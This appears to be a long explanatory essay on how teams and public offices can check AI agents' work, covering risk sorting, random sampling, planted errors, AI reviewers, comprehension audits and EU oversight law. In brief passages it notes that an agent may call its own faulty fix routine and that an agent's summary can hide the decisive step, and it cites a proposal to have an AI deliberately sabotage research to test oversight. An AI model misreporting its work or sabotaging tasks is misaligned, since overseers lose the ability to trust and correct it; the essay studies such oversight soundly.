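In the Swedish trial, radiologists saved time because only the scans that most needed a second reader got one. A software team can sort code changes in the same way. It can also measure how much its reviewers miss, make their work easier, or limit the damage from undetected errors.

### Sorting by risk and reversibility

A May 2026 meeting in Singapore of experts from AI companies, governments and universities produced a principle on human oversight that covers AI agents. Because nobody can approve every action in a long task, the principle is that people should decide at set points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. An agent that proves reliable can need fewer approvals. Singapore's government framework for agents lists four occasions for asking a person: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour,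 and limits that the user has set.

Sorting changes by risk can help reviewers catch more errors in the same amount of time. Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain an error, and the reviewers have 1,900 minutes. On the curve used earlier, a 19-minute check catches 85% of errors. If the reviewers spread their time evenly, each change gets 1.9 minutes and they catch about nine errors. Now suppose they can pick out 100 riskier changes that contain 30 of the errors. If they spend 19 minutes on each of those and read nothing else, they catch 25 or 26.

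Most of the errors that still escape are in the 900 changes that nobody read. Bad sorting can also catch fewer errors than skimming everything. If the "riskier" tenth were no riskier than the rest, it would contain five errors, and the reviewers would catch about four. With these numbers, sorting catches more errors than skimming only if the top tenth contains more than about ten of the 50.

It matters who sorts the changes, and the Singapore principle leaves that choice to the organisation that uses the agent. The organisation could rely on the developer, the agent or a fixed list of critical systems. A developer with a release to get out has a reason to call her change routine, and an agent that overlooked the time zone problem will probably call its fix routine too. A fixed list avoids both problems. The online shop's two-line date fix would count as high-risk because it affects what customers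 pay, even if nobody had thought of California. But a spelling correction on the checkout page would have to wait in the same queue.

Letting agents earn fewer approvals has a weakness as well, because careless reviewers find few errors and the agent then gets even less review.

### How Amazon brought back human review

Amazon seems to have used a fixed list of systems in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four serious incidents hit the company's retail site in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, internal documents described a temporary reset for about 335 critical systems, such as ordering and payments. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that two people had to review each change.

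Press reports disagree about whether AI was the reason. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026) and, in its own statement, called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false. It also said in the statement that only one incident involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. But according to the Financial Times account that Roytburg cites, an internal document had first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

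Amazon's denial and the reports of a reset can both be true, because the reset seems to have applied to changes to critical systems whether or not AI had helped write them. Amazon could therefore add reviewers without making a special rule for AI users. The claim about senior engineers remains disputed.

An earlier case is clearer because Amazon itself confirms the new check. In December 2025, its cloud division had a limited disruption that the Financial Times linked to Kiro, an AI coding tool. GeekWire reports that Amazon blamed a user's mistake in setting access controls, which it said could have happened with any tool. Amazon says it has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

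Neither case shows how well the extra review works. After a week with four serious incidents, the next month would probably have had fewer anyway. A second reviewer could have stopped the wiki incident only if she knew the page was out of date.

### Checking a random sample

A team can find out whether its routine changes really are routine by checking some of them at random. If 1% of changes contain an error, the chance that a randomly chosen change is clean is 99%, and the chance that 299 in a row are clean is

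0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495

or just under 5%. So if the team checks 299 changes and finds nothing, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% contain an error.

If a random sample of 299 items contains no errors, a reviewer can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below 1%, provided the check would have caught any error in the sample. If the check catches only 85% of errors, that limit rises to about 1.2%, and if it catches half, to about 2%. At 19 minutes each, 299 checks take 95 hours. A limit of 0.1% would require 2,995 checks.

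Random sampling is especially useful for large volumes because the sample hardly needs to grow with the total. Cigna's doctors, for example, rejected about 300,000 claims in two months. A doctor spending five minutes on each claim could have reviewed 299 randomly chosen rejections in about 25 hours. If one rejection in ten was wrong, she would have found about 30 mistakes and could have estimated the error rate to within a few percentage points.

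But a low average error rate doesn't rule out a single disastrous change. Even if a sample of 299 out of 100,000 changes contains no errors, the rest could contain several hundred. If exactly one of the 100,000 would delete the shop's customer records, the sample has a 0.3% chance of including it. The result also applies only to the agent that made the changes, so the team needs a new sample when the agent changes.

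Sampling works much better against an error that an agent repeats. If a date mistake affects one change in 20, a sample of 60 changes has a 95% chance of including at least one example. The team can then search the rest of the code for the same mistake.

### Planting errors to measure what reviewers miss

To interpret a sample, the team needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch. Airports measure this with threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon to an X-ray image of real luggage, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener that the weapon was artificial.

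A software team can plant errors in code in the same way. If a reviewer finds 70 of 100 planted errors, her detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 79%. If she also finds 14 real errors in the same batch, there were probably about 20, so she missed about six. If she finds 14 of only 20 planted errors, the interval widens to 46% to 88%, so a small test gives only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. A team could pool its reviewers' results, though that would hide differences between them.

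Planted errors may also help reviewers stay alert. Wolfe and colleagues had shown in an earlier experiment that people often miss things they seldom find. In 2007, they reported that people missed fewer targets after short bursts of practice with many targets and feedback. Reviewers may likewise look harder if they come across errors every day rather than every month.

If a team plants errors for reviewers to catch, someone has to invent plausible ones and make sure that none gets merged. Anthropic avoided that risk in its test of permission prompts by changing only the displayed text. Reviewers should also know that their team plants errors, though not when. In 2021, Linux developers banned the University of Minnesota from contributing because researchers there had submitted deliberately flawed changes without telling the code's maintainers.

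The measured rate applies only to the kinds of errors somebody thought to plant. The online shop could plant missing tests and wrong function names for a year without learning that its reviewers miss time zone errors. It can do better by planting copies of errors its reviewers missed in the past.

The same method can test automated checks. Chan and colleagues, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, propose that AI companies direct an AI system to subvert their research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, and see whether their oversight catches it. Chan and colleagues also suggest looking back at real defects and recording which reviews they had passed. This doesn't require artificial errors, but the company has to wait for something to go wrong.

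### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

When people see an AI system's answer first, they may look for reasons to accept it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a remedy in 2021 with 199 people. Participants had to replace a high-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal, with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. In one version, they chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion. In others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with these "cognitive forcing" designs than when they were shown the AI's answer with an explanation. But they liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

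Later tests with professionals are less encouraging. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's advice. Some of the radiologists recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's. They agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, so the method made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad.

Everett and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders in a trial with 70 clinicians working on difficult diagnoses. Clinicians scored 85% on average when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 75% with conventional resources and no AI, and the AI alone scored 90%. When the AI is better than the person, making her decide first may not improve accuracy much. It may still help her keep her own skill, but the trial didn't test that.

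*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) notes that an interruption helps only if it makes people think and doesn't become another habitual click. Before she looks at an agent's code, a reviewer can take two minutes to list what it must handle. For the refund change, she might write down cash, credit card, gift card and a mixture, then look for each. This would have led her to the missing gift card case. A list wouldn't help with cases the reviewer never thought of, such as customers in other time zones for a reviewer in London.

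### Making the work easier to check

The refund change was 2,000 lines long, so a formal inspection would take 10 to 20 hours. Suppose 1,800 of those lines only renamed things and 200 changed how much money customers got back. If the agent submitted them as two changes, a program could verify that the first changed only names, and a person could inspect the second in one to two hours. The developer's ten minutes would still be too short, but a colleague could finish the inspection in a morning.

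Splitting a change takes the agent little work, but the team has to insist on it and look at more requests, which may wear people down. Splitting can also hide errors in how the pieces work together. For example, one change might store expiry times in London time while another reads them as the customer's local time. Each would look correct to someone who saw only that change.

How easily people can check an agent's output depends on its form as well as its size. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues that a narrow coding agent whose work comes with tests and a record of every edit may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent that clicks through a website. When an agent uses a structured command, a program can check the command's form and permissions and record exactly what the agent asked for, whereas people have to reconstruct that information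 afterwards if the agent uses a mouse and screen.

Summaries are riskier. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a short result can hide the decisive step, and that the agent that did the work may also write the explanation that justifies it. In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a clearer display saved some time but didn't help people catch more wrong answers. For refunds, a table generated by running the code would be safer than the agent's description of it. Each row could show how a customer paid and what she got back, so a reviewer could spot a wrong amount without reading any code. The table still wouldn't reveal errors with a payment method that nobody had included.

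### Using AI to review the work

AI reviewers can read every change, but their measured accuracy varies widely. In 2025, Greptile tested its own AI code reviewer and four competing products on 50 real bugs. The products caught between 6% and 82% of the bugs, and Greptile's caught the most. A seller's choice of bugs and settings can easily affect such a ranking.

False alarms are also a problem. In 2025, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex look for security flaws in 11 open-source web applications. Only 14% of the flaws Claude Code reported and 18% of those Codex reported were real. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and Semgrep has an interest in showing that agents need its tools. Nobody knew how many flaws the applications contained, so the test couldn't measure how many the agents missed.

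Anthropic's auto mode looks more accurate in the company's own 2026 tests. But judging whether a command is dangerous is probably easier than judging whether code does what a shop needs, so those rates can't be assumed to apply to code review.

Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of faulty changes but also flags 10% of correct ones.

| Share of changes with an error | Errors caught per 1,000 changes | False alarms | Chance that a flag is right |
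|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

As the code improves, a smaller share of the flags are real errors, even though the reviewer is as good as before. The reviewer may still be worth having. At a 1% error rate, a developer who spends five minutes on each flag needs about nine hours to find eight errors. If she gave every change the 2.9-minute check from the cost calculation, she would need 48 hours and find two or three.

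This assumes she recognises a real error when the AI reviewer points to it. After dozens of false alarms, she may dismiss the next flag without reading it. She also needs to know what the AI reviewer misses. Since models tend to make the same mistakes, a second model may accept London time for the same reason the first one used it.

A different kind of checker could help more than another model. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an Amazon technique that combines AI with automated reasoning, in which software uses mathematical logic to establish what a program can do. Amazon says the technique finds rare bugs in open-source software that the most advanced models miss. Amazon is reporting on its own work, but the approach makes sense because logical analysis should fail in different ways from a language model. It can't determine which time zone the shop's customers expect, however, so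 somebody still has to state that requirement.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has shown that it is adequate. They are writing about companies that automate their own AI research, where an undetected flaw could end up in the next model. For an online shop, it is fairer to compare AI review with the hurried human review that a change would otherwise get.

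### Testing whether people still understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether anyone on the team still knows how the software works, which none of the methods so far reveals. The auditors would pick a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change in how a company trains its model, and study it without telling the people responsible. They would then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to prepare.

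For up to about ninety minutes, the contributors would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI tools to find and display material, but not to answer questions. At least one of them would have to understand each important part. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers in general don't know.

The auditors would then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure would pause any release that depends on the work until the team had fixed the shortfall, and repeated failures could suspend a unit's authority to release anything. The contributors could appeal, and a bad result would not count against them personally.

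The arithmetic is the same as for random sampling. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. With two auditors and three contributors in each ninety-minute meeting, 17 audits would take about 128 working hours. Preparation would add to that, and could easily take longer than the meetings.

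Bodkin and colleagues cite some evidence for the reasoning behind the audits. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs. In a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But nobody has yet piloted the audits, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature.

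Bodkin and colleagues also discuss several ways the audits could fail. They favour having someone other than the company choose the auditors, because auditors who depend on the company for income or access may not want to fail it. Contributors might also become scapegoats for work they had no time to understand. The proposed protection is to hold the team jointly responsible and forbid any punishment. That may be hard to keep up, because everyone will know whose answer stopped the release.

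A developer can pass the audit by understanding code that is still wrong. For example, a developer in London could explain every line of the discount fix and say that she chose London time deliberately. An audit is more useful after something has broken, since a team that passed should know where to look. Bodkin and colleagues designed the process for the largest AI companies and leave a version for ordinary software to future research. A small shop could start by asking a developer to explain, without the agent's help, how a refund gets from the customer's click to her bank account.

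### Limiting what an error can do

A team can also accept that it will miss some errors and limit the damage they cause. It can deny an agent access to the live database, keep backups, or release new code to a few customers first. These measures take time to set up, but they then cover even the changes that nobody reads.

Zhu and Cai suggest, as a rule of thumb, letting an agent do more only where there is evidence that its access is limited, failures are reliably detected and recovery is safe. This seems a good rule. An agent that can run only approved laboratory procedures, with physical safety locks, may deserve more trust than a seemingly harmless agent with unlimited access to a network and its passwords.

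Public documents about AI agents cover what agents can do in much more detail than how to repair damage they cause. Of the 63 papers, manuals and other public documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 40 clearly explained how agents use tools and 37 clearly explained how systems record their actions. Only six made clear where a person or rule could stop the agent, four described a check independent of the agent, and two described recovery. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose detailed documents, so vague sources don't explain the low numbers. However, companies may have controls that they don't publish.

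Shi and DiFranzo point out that asking for approval after a payment has gone through is too late. A team can restore old code in seconds, but it can't recall a message that a customer has read or data that someone has copied. For actions like sending messages or sharing data, restricting the AI's access helps more than an undo button.

Restrictions can also be set up incorrectly, as Amazon says the access controls were in the December incident. A team therefore has to test both its restrictions and its backups, since a backup that nobody has ever restored may not work.

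Releasing code gradually can also miss rare errors. Suppose one refund in 200 is split between a gift card and a credit card, and the new code handles 100 refunds on its first day. There is a 61% chance that none of them is a split refund. Even if one is, somebody has to notice that the amount is wrong. Customers may not report errors either, since someone whose discount code has stopped working may just close the page.

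The methods take different amounts of time and miss different problems, so a team gets more from combining methods with different weaknesses than from doubling its effort on one.

| Method | Time it takes | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by risk | Little once the list exists, then long checks for the top tier | Dangerous changes sorted as routine |
| Random sampling | About 95 hours for 299 checks of 19 minutes | Rare, disastrous errors |
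| Planted errors | Inventing them, reviewing them and keeping them out of the product | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Deciding first | A few minutes per item | Errors that the reviewer would make herself |
| Smaller changes and checkable output | Little to produce, but more requests to review | Errors between the pieces, and cases left out of the output |
| AI reviewers | Minutes per flag, mostly on false alarms | Errors that the agent and its reviewer share |
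| Comprehension audits | Several people for up to ninety minutes, plus preparation | Mistakes that the team understands but considers correct |
| Reversible actions and restricted access | Setting up, testing and maintaining them | Harm that nobody notices or can undo |

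## What the law requires and whether good-enough checking meets it

An online shop can mostly decide for itself how carefully to check an agent's work. A benefits office in the European Union has less freedom, because two EU laws limit how it can use computers to make decisions about people. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone.

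### Article 14 and the overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act, in the consolidated text of July 2026 published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, places the main duty for human oversight of high-risk systems on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The safeguards must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build some of them into the system and leave others to the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

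The provider must also enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

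Points (d) and (e) roughly correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and points (a) and (c) to epistemic access. Point (b) is weaker than it looks because an overseer can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it. Similarly, developers who knew of security incidents weren't more careful. A provider could put a warning on the screen and argue that it had complied.

Article 14 doesn't set a detection rate or a minimum time per decision. The word "effectively" arguably implies some such minimum, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open problem to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise their own automation bias.

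The article does specify how many people must check a system's output in one case. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. They must do so separately because a second officer who sees her colleague's signature may add her own without checking the match. But EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so these exceptions could remove much of the protection.

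### The deployer's duties and the new dates

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them. Some of the unemployed people whom Polish job centres profiled did not know that they were being profiled.

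Naming an overseer isn't enough. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, organisations often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have human oversight. A chart doesn't show whether the person on it can overrule the system or has time to look at its output. The "necessary support" required by Article 26 could reasonably include enough time, but the article doesn't mention time and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A dispute about an overseer's caseload might well depend on how a court interprets "necessary support".

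None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the duties apply can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, unless it changes the design significantly.

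The missing standards are supposed to explain how a person can reduce the risks in practice. Johann Laux, who studies oversight law at Oxford, said in an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that a company could hand an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then tick a box saying it had instructed her. To find out whether the instructions worked, it would have to test her afterwards. Laux would prefer the tests, but he accepted that they are slow and expensive, while checklists are cheap and easy to use at scale. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has meanwhile issued its own guideline on Article 14.

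### Why most coding agents fall outside these duties

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that fixes discount codes meets neither condition.

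A developer could also use the agent to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool would be high-risk, and its provider would have to make sure that recruiters could oversee it. But Article 14 is about overseeing the finished tool, not about reviewing the code behind it. (Other parts of the Act require the provider to test the tool and manage its quality.)

Dhanorkar and colleagues write that human oversight is becoming "a strict legal mandate" for engineering organisations, and expect it to conflict with the shortcuts they observed. Their warning is fair for developers of high-risk systems, whom they mention in particular. But Article 14 doesn't require a developer at the online shop to do any review.

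Like all providers and deployers, the shop does have to support its staff's AI literacy, whatever the risk. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to ensure sufficient literacy as far as they could. Under the Omnibus, they now only have to take measures that support it, and needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual. A short training course might therefore be enough.

Even for agents that are high-risk, Gardhouse and colleagues find the oversight rules poorly suited, because companies design agents to work largely without people.

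### When a human signature doesn't count as a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, and it covers simple software as well as AI. It generally prohibits decisions, such as refusing someone a loan, that are based "solely" on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on her. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on her explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, she can give her side, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene.

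Under guidelines that European data protection regulators revised in February 2018, a company can't avoid these rules by having a clerk click "confirm". Human involvement has to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

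An organisation that gives a decision only a token review therefore needs one of the exceptions, just as it would with no review at all. The token review doesn't by itself make the decision unlawful.

The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases. So having a person make the final decision doesn't protect the company that produces the score if that person nearly always follows the score.

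The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Assessing this must include considering how far the decision rests on profiling (automated evaluation of a person), among other factors. The UK law is looser in that it lets organisations make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about them and offer a way to comment, reach a human and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

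All of these rules depend on a distinction between human and automated decisions that is hard to make in practice. An official may have every power the regulators list and still routinely agree with the computer. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that the distinction is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally controls.

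### Two hundred confirmations a day

Suppose that in 2028 a benefits office in the EU buys a new system that reads claimants' records and recommends granting or refusing a benefit. One official confirms 200 recommendations in a working day of seven and a half hours. That gives her two and a quarter minutes for each, but reading a file properly takes 15. Both laws apply, because the AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits as high-risk, and because refusing a benefit has a legal effect.

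A regulator would probably start with what the official can see and do. If her screen shows only a score and a button, she can't consider the relevant data. If she has to justify every disagreement but never an agreement, as the Polish counsellors did, her formal authority to disagree means little in practice.

The regulator could then look at the logs. If the official confirmed 50 cases within a minute, the office would find it hard to call that a review. A low override rate wouldn't show whether her checking was adequate without evidence of how many wrong recommendations she catches.

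Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect a system's failures after using it repeatedly. In his research, systems that gave direct answers made people rely on them more over time, and people then missed even obvious errors. So the office should test the official after six months in the job, not only at the end of her training. It could mix 20 recommendations it knows are wrong into her queue. If she confirms any, the office could correct them before they affect a claimant. If she catches only two of the 20, her training certificate is poor evidence that her oversight is effective.

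If the office can't give her more time, it could have her spend the whole day reading 30 files thoroughly and accept the system's recommendations for the other 170 claimants. She could pick the 30 at random, or the office could give her all the refusals if there are about 30. The two laws treat these choices differently. No regulator has enforced Article 14 yet, so the assessments here are interpretations of the texts, not settled law.

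| Arrangement | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| The official confirms all 200, with about two minutes for each | Hard to defend without evidence that she catches errors | Probably 200 automated decisions |
| She reads a random 30 | Good for monitoring, but doubtful as the only safeguard | At least 170 automated decisions |
| She decides the 30 refusals and the system grants the rest | Probably acceptable if the office has tested the grants | 170 automated decisions, lawful if a law authorises them with safeguards |
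| Seven officials read every file | Acceptable if they are competent and free to disagree | 200 human decisions |

Sampling works better under the AI Act than under Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, and checking a sample helps the office meet its duty to monitor the system. Article 22 protects each person separately, so a claimant whose file nobody opened has received an automated decision, even if an official read other files carefully.

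Sorting by risk can meet both laws only if the office admits that it is automating the easy cases, has a legal basis for doing so, and sorts the cases sensibly. The official should see reduced awards as well as refusals, because a grant that is too small can also harm the claimant.

### Who takes the blame

If one of the 200 confirmations is wrong, the official's name is on it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

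*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses a fatal crash of an Uber test car in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, while an employee was supposed to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake without touching either. The car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Nobody had programmed it to recognise a person crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing, so it spent about four seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about a person's reaction time.

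The driver wasn't simply a scapegoat. She had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, since about six seconds before the crash, and a driver watching the road might have braked. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, and investigators also criticised its safety culture. Chiodo and colleagues write that criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, and that the law failed to hold the company accountable. (Uber did reach a private settlement with relatives of the woman who died.)

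The developer who had ten minutes to review 2,000 lines of refund code is in a similar position, though she at least knew she hadn't read them. In both cases, blaming only the final reviewer gives the company little reason to change the job.

### A formal analysis of human involvement

Chiodo and colleagues try to make the different kinds of human involvement precise with an idea from computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here, the outside source is a person. If x is the input, h is the machine's own calculation and f is the person's judgment, there are three main arrangements:

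- In trivial monitoring, the output is h(x), or nothing if the person stops the machine.
- In an endpoint action, the output is f(h(x)). The machine prepares the case and the person's answer is the result.
- In an involved interaction, the machine first asks q₁ = h₁(x), then uses the answer to work out its next question, q₂ = h₂(x, f(q₁)), and so on.

A question counts only if different answers can lead to different possible outputs. If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, that is trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, the driver's choice is an endpoint action. If the driver and the planner settle the stops and priorities together, that is an involved interaction.

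Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring doesn't satisfy either the GDPR or the AI Act, and that regulators currently understand meaningful oversight as an endpoint action. They describe SCHUFA as an endpoint action that in practice worked like trivial monitoring. The benefits official's oversight could also become trivial monitoring if she is free to choose the outcome but always chooses the one the system recommends. Chiodo and colleagues would prefer the law to encourage involved interaction. The official might, for example, have to specify which of a claimant's circumstances matter before the system recommends anything, so she would have to think about the case and would see more of how the system reached its result.

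However, this classification depends on what a person's answers can change, not on how much thought she gives them. A developer's answers to permission prompts can change what a coding agent does next, so a session with 50 prompts would count as an involved interaction, the kind Chiodo and colleagues favour. Yet almost all of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command at that stage. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that many small exchanges can hide superficial engagement.

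Chiodo and colleagues also describe a trade-off between explanation and responsibility. If an official answers ten questions along the way, the record shows more about how the system reached its result, but it is harder to tell which answer caused an error. If she only signs at the end, her contribution is clear but the earlier steps are not. They call this trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong, because investigators with a complete record could sometimes rerun the system with one answer changed and see whether the result changes. This would work less well for AI models that give different results each time.

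When nobody can identify the decisive step, Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases. Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and some of the workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, but nobody could tell whose fibres had caused it. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, so that a victim could claim full compensation from one employer. For a wrongly refused benefit, a similar approach might divide the cost between the company that made the system and the office that allowed two minutes per case, so liability wouldn't have to start with the official.

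### Which shortcuts to accept

Dhanorkar and colleagues call the developers' heuristics "necessary adaptations" and invite a debate about which ones are worth adopting and which carry risks that need to be reduced. That framing is reasonable for software, where the law leaves the choice largely to the company. It is less convincing for the benefits office, because an official with 200 cases may need to settle for a quick look at a score, but the office created that need by assigning her so many.

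Ben Green would question whether the office should have the system at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable and shifts responsibility to front-line staff. Laux said in the podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human isn't effective.

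Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the system. The benefits office would therefore have to run the test with 20 wrong recommendations before signing the contract.

One possible reply is that imperfect oversight can still be useful. An official who catches a third of wrong refusals helps the people who received them, as long as nobody claims that she catches them all. Green's argument is stronger against that claim than as a reason to remove the official. Public approval also has limits, because a majority may approve a system whose errors fall on a small group of claimants.

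Laux starts from the same evidence that overseers are unreliable, but he would keep them. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he compares them to officials in a democracy. Citizens don't simply trust officials to be competent and honest, so elections, courts and divided powers limit the damage if they aren't. He proposes six principles for building similar distrust into oversight, including limited terms for overseers and collective decisions. The benefits office might rotate its officials, or have a second one decide some cases again without seeing the first answer. The second decision would reveal some careless confirmations, but both officials may miss the same errors if they have two minutes per file.

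Ali Shah, who advises companies on responsible AI at Accenture, said in the same podcast that a technology that isn't ready for a medical use may not be the right one at that moment. But a rule against using anything people can't supervise would go too far. Nobody can supervise a fuel-injector pump as it runs, but engineers make it safe by other means. Not using a system can also mean losing its benefits. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI support helped radiologists find more cancers.

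At the benefits office, deciding cases without the system wouldn't save any work. Deciding 200 cases a day at 15 minutes each takes seven officials, as many as reading every file behind the system's recommendations. The office bought the system to avoid paying seven people. If a law allows automatic grants, the office can lawfully save six of those salaries by having one official spend her day on the 30 refusals. Having her confirm all 200 recommendations instead would save the same amount, but claimants who lose their benefits would get about two minutes of her attention instead of 15.
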